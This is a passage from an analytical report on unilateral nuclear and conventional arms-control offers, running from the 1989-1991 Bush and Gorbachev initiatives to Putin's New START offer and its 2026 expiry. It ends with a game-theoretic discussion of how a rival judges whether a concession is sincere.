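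Bush's proposal was lopsided, like Carter's 1977 proposal for deep cuts, but the Soviet reaction was much friendlier. Gorbachev had already accepted that the side with more weapons should give up more, and his December speech had started the process without waiting for a treaty. The proposal also helped Bush with his allies by allowing NATO to postpone the quarrel over short-range missiles until conventional cuts were under way. Bush was responding to Gorbachev and trying to regain the initiative from him.

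The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was signed on 19 November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Governments had to exchange detailed information about their forces and accept inspections. The treaty did not include Bush's limit on troops, which events had already made obsolete.

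The revolutions of 1989 brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and by March 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw all its troops from Hungary and Czechoslovakia. This makes it hard to say how much the 1988 speech contributed to the treaty. The speech did make unequal cuts look possible before the revolutions, which then made such cuts almost unavoidable. Soviet cooperation was incomplete, since the army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, before the treaty was signed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

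### GRIT or economic weakness

In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), Alan Collins asked whether Gorbachev used Osgood's strategy of announced concessions and whether it helped end the Cold War. On the moratorium, Bidgood and Revill quote his conclusion that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives". They also cite Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who found that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied countries and a few officials in the Reagan administration.

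Gorbachev's behaviour fits GRIT in several ways. He announced the test halt in advance, started it on the promised date and kept it up for a long time even though the United States did not reciprocate. He also took steps in other areas, including a freeze on SS-20 deployments in April 1985, which Reagan rebuffed. But Osgood advised against telling the rival how to respond, and Gorbachev asked the United States to stop testing too. The troop cuts fit that rule better because he did not demand a particular response. They were much larger than Osgood would have recommended for a first step, but Gorbachev had already taken other steps by 1988.

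Collins's claim about distrust is more convincing for public opinion than for American policy. Washington's position on a moratorium did not change between August 1985 and August 1986. Officials who came to trust Gorbachev by 1988 had also seen him accept intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty and begin withdrawing from Afghanistan, so the effect of the test halt is hard to isolate.

The main alternative explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford military competition with the United States. American officials had noticed the strain early. In August 1985 Matlock did not expect Gorbachev to move money from the military to civilians. He thought the question was whether Gorbachev could afford an unusually large increase in military spending without endangering an already weak economy. By 1988 Gorbachev was cutting the army, which suggests that the pressure had grown or that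 he was more willing to act on it. Supporters of Reagan's policy would add that American competition made the burden worse.

Economic weakness explains the troop cuts better than the moratorium, because soldiers and tanks are expensive to maintain, while pausing nuclear tests saved comparatively little. But economic weakness does not explain some of Gorbachev's choices. If he had only wanted to save money, he could have disbanded divisions deep inside the Soviet Union, or kept the cuts for the Vienna talks three months later and demanded Western reductions in exchange. Instead he announced the cuts before the talks and included the forward tank units that frightened NATO most.

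Economic need probably made large cuts attractive to Gorbachev, and his wish to reduce Western fear helped determine which forces he cut and how he announced the cuts. The two motives did not conflict. Withdrawing a tank division moves it just as far from the border if the government is also trying to save money, though American officials in the 1950s had discounted Khrushchev's troop cuts partly because they thought saving money was his motive.

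The American response was also less generous than GRIT would predict. Bush responded to the Soviet Union's unilateral cuts of 1988 by offering to withdraw 30,000 troops, but only under a treaty that would require the Soviet Union to withdraw more than ten times as many.

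## Bush and Gorbachev's matching nuclear cuts in 1991

President Bush spent his first four months in office deciding how to answer Gorbachev's troop cuts. In 1991 he prepared a much larger offer in about five weeks. He announced it on television on 27 September, and Gorbachev replied with similar pledges on 5 October. These pledges and a second round in January 1992 became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They dealt mainly with short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons such as artillery shells. No treaty limited the warheads for these weapons at the time, and none does today.

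### Why Bush did not wait for a treaty

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they were taking power. The coup collapsed within three days. For the first 24 hours, American officials thought they might again face a Soviet Union run by hardliners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. They also worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush later said he did not believe the risk of an attack on the United States had grown during the coup, but he thought more could be done to handle and dismantle Soviet warheads safely.

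Bush was most concerned about short-range weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of them, many in republics that were trying to break away, so he wanted rapid action on them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*.

A treaty would have taken too long. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut their long-range weapons, on 31 July 1991, about a decade after they started negotiating. Cuts to short-range weapons would probably have been harder to negotiate, because a nuclear shell fits in a truck and inspectors would have had to count warheads in storage rather than missiles in silos. START did not enter into force until December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up and its successor states first had to settle who would take on its obligations.

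Bush also wanted to save money. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion by 1990 and was growing. Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, recalled Bush asking whether "there was anything we could do militarily to save money" and also show that the world had changed.

By then the weapons had few defenders. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff to study how useful they were. According to NTI, a nuclear security research organisation, the study recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were accurate. Some in the Navy wanted to take nuclear cruise missiles off surface ships, which Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had favoured since the mid-1980s. NATO had already called for talks on short-range weapons to begin that autumn. After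 Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, almost everything within range of shells based in Germany was in friendly countries.

Bush was therefore giving up bargaining chips that were losing their value, much as Nixon had with biological weapons. He could probably have traded them for Soviet concessions in the NATO talks, but only if the Soviet government survived long enough to carry out its side of the deal.

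### Five weeks of preparation

Bush and Scowcroft began discussing the idea immediately after the coup. They kept the group small and left out the State Department until the last moment. Some of the strongest resistance came from civilians at the Pentagon. Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, opposed the recommendation to scrap nuclear artillery shells. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff thought that short-range weapons based abroad and at sea were essential for convincing allies that the United States would defend them.

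Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, wrote the main study of these decisions. She wrote that saying "no" was not an option, because Bush obviously intended to go ahead. But Sokov and Potter report that the Pentagon's civilians won one concession by insisting that the United States keep many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. It did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

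Allies heard about the plan on the day of the broadcast. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, letters reached selected leaders when their offices opened on 27 September. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He asked for their reactions, but it was too late for detailed consultation. Scowcroft told NATO's secretary general by phone that one of the weapons Bush was cancelling, a new missile for aircraft in Europe, was "a terrible program".

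Bush called Gorbachev at 9:22 a.m. Washington time. The White House's official note of the call, *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), records that Gorbachev had already received the letter and asked his defence and foreign ministries for a preliminary analysis. He called the plan a major initiative.

In 1985 American officials resented learning of Gorbachev's test moratorium only a day before he announced it. Bush gave Gorbachev even less notice of his own cuts in 1991. Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush's personal involvement may have helped, and a telephone call gives the other leader a chance to ask questions. But relations were also better than in 1985, which probably mattered more.

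Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, reported that many senior Soviet political and military officials did not think the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond. The prospect of saving money may have helped persuade them. On 16 October, eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11,033 million roubles, a significant part of the military budget. His estimate came too late to have won over the doubters, but they may have expected savings in general. The officials who drafted the reply also considered scrapping all Soviet nuclear bombers, which would have saved more, but the new defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, an air force officer, rejected the idea.

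### What each side promised

Bush said the United States would carry out its measures whatever the Soviet Union did. He then invited Moscow to take comparable steps. The table lists the American measures and the invitation beside Gorbachev's reply.

| Weapons | What the United States would do regardless | What Bush invited Moscow to do | What Gorbachev promised on 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy all of them | Destroy all of them | Destroy artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
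| Short-range weapons at sea and on land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Do the same | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
| Heavy bombers | Take them off alert | No request | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for elimination under START off alert and scrap them faster once it was ratified | Do the same | Take 503 land-based missiles off alert; retire three more missile submarines |
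| Mobile long-range missiles | Cancel two mobile missile programmes | Keep mobile missiles in their garrisons | Keep rail-based missiles at their bases, build no more launchers for them, cancel a small mobile missile |
| New weapons | Cancel a new short-range missile for bombers | Stop developing multiple-warhead land-based missiles; modernise only one single-warhead type | Cancel a short-range missile for bombers and stop modernising rail-based missiles |
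| Command | Put strategic forces under one command | No request | Do the same |

Gorbachev matched Bush most closely on short-range weapons. Bush promised to destroy "many" naval warheads and Gorbachev only "some", though Gorbachev also proposed that both countries destroy all of them. He promised to confine the Soviet mobile missiles carried on trains, but not those on trucks.

In other areas, Gorbachev offered more than Bush had asked for. He promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below START's limit of 6,000, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. The US National Intelligence Council's brief *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) concluded that he made the extra cut partly to get a similar one from Washington. The analysts also thought he wanted to keep central control of nuclear weapons and respond to pressure from the republics to spend less on defence.

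Bush's offer was least generous on long-range weapons. He proposed a treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which Soviet planners relied on most. He left American missile submarines alone, though one of them could still have destroyed the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour. Carter had sought a similar deal in 1977 without success. Koch notes that only the proposed treaty and a dialogue between the two countries depended on Soviet agreement, and Bush did not delay his other measures for the treaty.

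The two governments immediately began working out the practical details of their presidents' pledges. The *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), a Soviet document, describes a nine-hour day of talks on 6 October between Aleksei Obukhov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and Reginald Bartholomew, an American under secretary of state. Although the pledges were unilateral, each government needed to know what the other meant by them.

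### The second round

The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of December. On 28 January 1992 Bush told Congress that the United States would stop building B-2 bombers after the twentieth, cancel its small intercontinental missile and stop making new warheads for its submarine missiles. He also offered deeper cuts, including cutting submarine warheads by about a third, if the former Soviet republics gave up all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

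Yeltsin answered the next day as president of an independent Russia. He said Russia would end production of two types of heavy bomber and of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. He also repeated Gorbachev's promises on short-range weapons and replaced some of the vague wording with fractions. Russia would destroy a third of its tactical naval warheads, half its air-defence warheads and half its tactical bombs. But Yeltsin did not publish the totals, so outsiders still could not calculate how many warheads he meant.

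### What happened to the warheads

The United States withdrew about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from bases abroad, and about 500 nuclear weapons from ships, submarines and naval aircraft. Bush announced in July 1992 that the withdrawals were complete. Dismantling took longer, and the United States did not take apart the last nuclear artillery shell until 2003. It kept several hundred nuclear aircraft bombs in Europe, which Bush had never offered to remove.

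The Soviet promise was larger but much harder to measure. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that if Gorbachev carried it out, almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads would be destroyed or put in central storage, with more than half destroyed. The Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces* reproduces part of the assessment. The analysts questioned whether Gorbachev could fully keep his promise. They expected elimination to take at least several years and thought he would ask for technical and perhaps financial help. Congress was already preparing to provide aid through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states transport, store and dismantle their weapons.

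Some results came quickly. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991) includes a progress report that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October. The report listed six missile submarines as already decommissioned, all heavy bombers as off alert, and all 36 rail-based launchers as permanently at their bases. The 503 land-based missiles that were to come off alert carried 1,154 warheads. The United States could check some of this by satellite because submarines and missile trains are large, but it could not count artillery shells in a bunker that way.

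By May 1992 Russia had moved the remaining tactical warheads from the other republics to its own territory. The number it then destroyed is much less clear. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. Russian officials later said they had cut it by three-quarters, which could mean a reduction of 9,000 warheads or more than 16,000, depending on the starting figure. Recent American estimates put the remaining Russian stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000.

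### The dispute over Russia's part

Neither president's pledges were legally binding, and the two sides never agreed on a way to verify them. Bush could not have arranged inspections in time for a September announcement, and inspecting warhead storage would also have meant opening some of the most secret sites in both countries. Without inspections, though, the United States had no agreed way to check whether Russia had finished its cuts.

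Russia's own reports suggested that it was behind schedule. In April 2000, Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov told a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that Russia had destroyed a third of its tactical naval warheads and half its air-defence warheads and bombs, as Yeltsin had promised. He said it was about to finish destroying its artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines. Yeltsin's target date for some of this work had already passed.

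In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that it had carried out practically all of them. It also rejected the idea that Russia was obliged to make the reductions, which it called gestures of goodwill. Russia did indeed have no legal obligation, and Bush's promises were not legally binding either. But the ministry's argument was less convincing politically, since Gorbachev and Yeltsin had publicly announced specific steps in response to American ones, and the United States had destroyed its own weapons partly because it expected Moscow to carry out those steps.

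American officials have continued to make this complaint, especially about warheads for short-range land-based missiles, which Gorbachev had promised to eliminate completely. Russia's Iskander is a missile of this type, and Western governments believe it can carry a nuclear warhead. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether Russia kept its old warheads or destroyed them and then built new ones. A treaty would normally have distinguished between the two and banned both.

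Both countries have since moved away from the restraint of 1991. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which Congress later funded. In 2023 President Putin said Russia had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which had sent its last such weapons to Russia in 1992. Even so, the withdrawals lasted about three decades, longer than many treaties.

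### Breaking a deadlock or recording a friendship

Bidgood reads Bush's approach as a use of GRIT to break down each side's image of the other as an enemy. The offer fits GRIT in form, since Bush acted without waiting for a promise and invited a response. But that image had already mostly changed. In August 1990 the Soviet Union had joined the United States in calling for an international halt to arms supplies to Iraq, and the two governments had since concluded treaties on conventional forces and strategic weapons. Both had also largely completed their latest programmes of strategic modernisation, whereas American modernisation was in full swing when Reagan's officials rejected the test moratorium of 1985.

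Sokov and Potter found that Moscow's reasons for agreeing were much like Washington's. Soviet officials also worried about nuclear security, and the CIA noted that eliminating nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical warheads in the non-Russian republics. Soviet officials could want those warheads removed without trusting Bush very much.

NATO's proposed talks on short-range weapons had not begun, so Bush's offer did not revive a stalled negotiation. The obstacle to cuts at sea was largely American, because Washington had long refused to negotiate limits on naval forces. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush could remove the obstacle by order once he and the Navy no longer wanted the weapons.

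The exchange probably owed more to an existing friendship and a shared fear than to any power of a public offer to overcome distrust. Bush's method did add speed. The National Security Archive (2016) argues that without the exchange, hundreds if not thousands of warheads would have been in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union collapsed. That may overstate the difference, because Moscow had its own reasons to withdraw them. But the Soviet Union had less than three months left when Gorbachev replied, and ordinary treaty talks would hardly have started before it collapsed.

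Bidgood and Revill credit the initiatives with helping to prepare the START II treaty, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993. The treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, as Bush had proposed, but it never entered into force.

Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear tests had a more lasting effect, although Bush had not asked for it. Yeltsin extended the halt, and members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill to stop American tests for a year. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since.

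## Russian and American offers before and after New START expired

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. While it was in force, Obama proposed deeper cuts in 2013, and Vladimir Putin proposed a moratorium on medium-range missiles in 2019 and an informal continuation of New START's limits in 2025. None of these offers produced an agreement.

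### Obama's Berlin speech

On 19 June 2013 Obama said in Berlin that the United States could safely reduce its deployed strategic weapons by up to one third, and that he would try to negotiate cuts with Russia. The full cut would have lowered the ceiling from 1,550 warheads to a little over 1,000. He also promised to seek reductions in tactical weapons in Europe, which New START did not cover.

Russian officials objected that the United States was still building missile defences. Deeper cuts would make this worry worse, because a defence that could stop only a few missiles would matter more against a smaller Russian force. Russian officials also wanted other nuclear states to join any further reductions. In August Obama cancelled a summit in Moscow, partly because Russia had given asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Russia annexed Crimea the following March.

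Obama's advisers had concluded that the United States did not need the extra warheads, so he could have ordered the cut himself, as Bush had done with short-range weapons in 1991. Making the cut depend on Russia was easier to defend in Congress, where many Republicans opposed reductions outside a treaty, but it meant that a Russian refusal left the American arsenal unchanged. A unilateral cut would have avoided that problem, but it would not have answered the Russian complaint about missile defence.

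### The moratorium on medium-range missiles

On 1 February 2019 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which had grown out of Reagan's zero option. It accused Russia of fielding a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range over the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and accused the United States of building missile defence launchers in Europe that could also fire banned cruise missiles.

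The next day Putin said Russia would not deploy medium-range missiles in Europe or any other region until American ones appeared there. That September he wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries, and to the heads of the European Union and NATO, to explain the offer and say he was open to discussing verification.

NATO dismissed the moratorium as not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. If NATO was right, the offer would have kept American missiles out of Europe while Russia kept its own, much as Andropov's 1982 offer would have. Putin partly addressed this in October 2020 by offering to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO showed similar restraint, and by proposing mutual inspections. But he also said the missile was not deployed there, which NATO did not believe.

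Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control specialist, defends the moratorium in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. He writes that Washington showed no interest in discussing it until early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He also complains that most NATO governments ignored a Russian display of the disputed missile in January 2019. They had some reason to ignore it, because a display on the ground could not show how far the missile would fly.

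Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Putin called this "a forced move" in the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025) and blamed the deployment of American and other Western-made missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The United States had tested such missiles and sent some abroad temporarily.

Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the missile race in Europe, because Russia deployed no such weapons on a meaningful scale before mid-2025. He acknowledges that Russian industry may instead have been unable to build them. The moratorium left Russia free to develop new missiles. In November 2024 it fired one, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in December 2025 it put the missile on duty in Belarus.

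### Putin's offer to keep the New START limits

By 2025 New START was only partly working. Inspections never resumed after the pandemic, because in 2022 Russia refused an American request to restart them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. The United States later stopped carrying out its own verification duties, but both sides said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until it expired.

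On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia was prepared to observe the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for one year after 5 February 2026, and would then decide whether to continue. He said this was feasible only if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" and avoided steps that upset the balance of deterrence. He said American plans to expand missile defence, including interceptors in space, could nullify the effort. He did not offer to restore inspections or exchanges of data.

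Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, pointed out that Putin had not asked for an agreement or even an American announcement. Washington could have accepted by quietly staying under the limits. But the condition about missile defence was vague and gave Putin a reason to abandon the arrangement over weapons that New START had never limited.

Putin did not tell Trump about the offer beforehand, according to TASS's *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension*. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, nevertheless said the offer sounded "pretty good". On 5 October, Trump told reporters that it "sounds like a good idea to me" (Reuters, *Putin's offer on N arms control sounds like a good idea*, 2025). His administration did not follow up with a formal reply. In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," according to DW (2026).

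American specialists mostly gave cautious arguments for accepting the offer. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from a Stanford University research centre, argued that the nuclear balance would not change much in a year and that the United States would keep the option of adding warheads later. The year could also be used to explore a longer agreement. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington ignored the offer and began adding its own. VCDNP's *End of New START*, from a research centre in Vienna, cited a precedent from the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union informally observed the unratified SALT II treaty.

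The argument against accepting Russia's offer was that the United States could not fully check the proposed limit. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, urged American officials to ask, before answering, why Putin was making the offer now and what they wanted from Russia.

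### Expiry without a reply

On 4 February 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that Washington had not formally responded through official channels and had "deliberately" left the Russian ideas unanswered. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the ministry concluded that neither country was still bound by the treaty or by their parallel promises to respect its limits.

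The treaty expired the next day. The closest Putin got to an answer was a social media post by Trump a few hours later, which said the treaty had been badly negotiated and was "being grossly violated". Instead of extending it, Trump wanted American experts to work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

Private talks came closer to a deal than the public statements suggested. American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months while they restarted negotiations. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. According to The New Arab's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, Leavitt said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep to the old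 terms during new negotiations.

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would continue to as long as the United States did too. He added that he had reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. The next day his ministry said its earlier position had not changed. This was compatible with Lavrov's statement, since Russia was claiming the right to exceed the limits but said it had not yet done so. Stefanovich wrote in March that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits to some extent. Putin's offer may therefore have partly worked for a time without any American reply.

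### What is known of the numbers

The table gives estimates of the three largest nuclear arsenals from about the time the treaty expired. The Russian and Chinese figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. The American figures come from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The stockpile figures exclude retired Russian and American warheads that are waiting to be dismantled.

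| Country | Deployed warheads | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,770 | about 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,796 | about 4,400 |
| China | 34 | about 620 |

A total above 1,550 does not by itself mean that a country exceeded New START's limit. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, while these estimates include the weapons kept at bomber bases. The American figure also includes some short-range bombs in Europe.

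The Russian figure is more ambiguous. SIPRI estimated that Russia had 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and about 704 available on submarines, for a total of 1,596, slightly above the limit before any bombers are counted. An American government report had said that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Neither the estimate nor the report proves a breach, because outsiders have to estimate how many warheads each missile carries. SIPRI's estimate of Russian deployed warheads had risen four years in a row, from 1,588 in 2022.

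These estimates do not show whether either country has added warheads since February. Both could do so without building new missiles. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each and 30 B-52 bombers that it had converted to carry only conventional weapons. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on some of the missiles and make the bombers nuclear-capable again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers.

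Each government could cite the other's spare capacity as a danger. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the United States' declared readiness to use its reserve, according to the Russian state media report *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (Sputnik, 2026). Gottemoeller had feared that Russia could use its own reserve faster than the United States could. Both concerns were arguments for a mutual freeze, but they also gave each side a reason to prepare for an arms race.

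By August 2026 Moscow saw no point in making further offers. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump raised the subject again on 19 October 2026, when he said he was ready to discuss nuclear weapons and "denuclearisation" with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about 90 minutes.

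Trump opened by saying their countries were "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth". He gave no figure and announced no American cuts. Xi called for nuclear weapons to be banned and completely destroyed. He also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

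The joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It added that the three countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, observed that this dialogue had no date, venue or agenda. The leaders did not announce treaty negotiations, and Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

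A crisis communication system could be useful even if no country gives up any warheads. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in contact at working level. But the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had repeated the main sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later.

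China did not change its position on limits. It has long said that the United States and Russia, which each have more than 5,000 warheads including retired ones, must make substantial cuts before it will accept restrictions on its own arsenal of just over 600. Equal percentage cuts or a freeze at present numbers would preserve their advantage. A small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so revealing where the weapons are would be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia.

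China's growing arsenal makes this reasoning less persuasive. American officials worry that they may soon have to deter two large nuclear powers at once, and China has not said publicly how large an arsenal it intends to build. Xi's call for abolition did not commit China to stop building in the meantime. Gorbachev's 1986 plan also called for the two largest nuclear powers to make the first cuts, but the Soviet Union was one of the two.

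### Why these offers drew so little

Washington and Moscow each accused the other of breaking New START. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, and other officials made many complaints about Russia, and the treaty clearly required the inspections that Russia refused in 2022. Russia answered that American missile defences contradicted the treaty's preamble, which recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and that American hostility had fundamentally changed the security situation. Russia's legal case was weaker, because the preamble put no limit on defences and the treaty had no provision for suspending inspections. France, an American ally, held Russia responsible for the treaty's end.

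Violations cannot explain everything. Bush knew when he made his 1991 offer that the Soviet Union had been running a secret biological weapons programme. But the Soviet government was withdrawing its armies from Eastern Europe at the time, whereas Trump was dealing with a Russian government fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945.

The war in Ukraine damaged arms control. Russia made explicit nuclear threats during the war, which increased opposition in Europe and the United States to any further cuts. Trump said that nuclear talks with Russia might have to wait until the war was over. In 2023, Putin objected to letting Americans inspect Russian bomber bases while, he said, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. After Ukraine struck several of these bases in 2025, Russia moved many of its bombers to remote airfields.

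The lack of inspections also mattered more than it had in 1963, because each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory but could not detect warheads inside missiles that way. The unverified promises of 1991 added to the problem. DiNanno called Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out. He wanted a treaty on all Russian nuclear weapons, including new types that New START's negotiators had not anticipated. Extending the old limits would have addressed none of these problems, but rejecting the extension did not limit the tactical weapons or the new types either.

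The later offers also came at a bad time, because a freeze is harder to accept when new weapons are about to arrive. Bidgood and Revill conclude that unilateral initiatives tend to do better when both sides have finished a round of weapons development, as they largely had by 1991. In 2025 the United States, Russia and China were all modernising their forces. Trump ordered the Pentagon that year to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with the other two, and in August 2026 NBC reported that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

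China's nuclear build-up gives American planners a reason to want more warheads than a treaty with Russia alone would allow, whereas in 1963 Khrushchev's quarrel with Beijing gave him a reason to deal with Kennedy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that any new agreement should include China, though Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without it. Russia wants an agreement to take British and French weapons into account.

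China urged Washington to "respond positively" to Putin's offer, which would have restrained the Russian and American arsenals but not China's. Bidgood and Revill expect financial and political support for modernisation to level off eventually, and think unilateral steps may then become more useful. The three countries may not reach that point at the same time, since China started from a much smaller force.

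## How a rival judges whether an offer is sincere

A leader who wants an agreement and a leader who wants an advantage can give the same speech, so the rival has to guess which one it is facing. If it guesses wrong, it may disarm in front of an enemy or turn down a real chance to slow an arms race.

### How a concession can build trust

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, set out when one state can reassure another. His model has two states, each either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. They deal with each other twice, first over a minor issue and then over a more important one.

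A concession on the minor issue is risky because the other side may take advantage of it. An untrustworthy state might still make one if it expected to win the other's trust and exploit it later. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it just to deceive, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it.

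Osgood's GRIT starts with small steps to protect the first mover, but in Kydd's model a very small step proves little, since a hostile state would take it too. Osgood's advice to keep taking steps for a long time helps only if the rival learns something from each new step that it did not learn from the previous ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the first mover wants an agreement, and that a sincere leader would make a certain gesture 90 percent of the time. How much the rival learns from the gesture depends on how often an insincere leader would also make it.

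In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders in this position, 30 are sincere, and 27 of those make the gesture. If the gesture is easy to fake and 60 percent of the 70 insincere leaders also make it, they add another 42. Only 27 of these 69 leaders are sincere, so the rival's belief that a leader who makes the gesture is sincere rises from 30 to 39 percent. If the gesture is hard to fake and only 10 percent of the insincere leaders make it, they add 7. Then 27 of 34 are sincere, and the rival's belief rises to 79 percent.

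The rival also has to consider what it could gain or lose. Suppose it gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it arms while the first mover holds back, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while the first mover arms. Let *b* be the chance that the first mover is sincere and will keep its word. Holding back is then worth 4*b* on average, and arming is worth 3*b* + 2(1 − *b*), or 2 + *b*. Holding back is the better choice when *b* is above two thirds.

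| | Easy to fake | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
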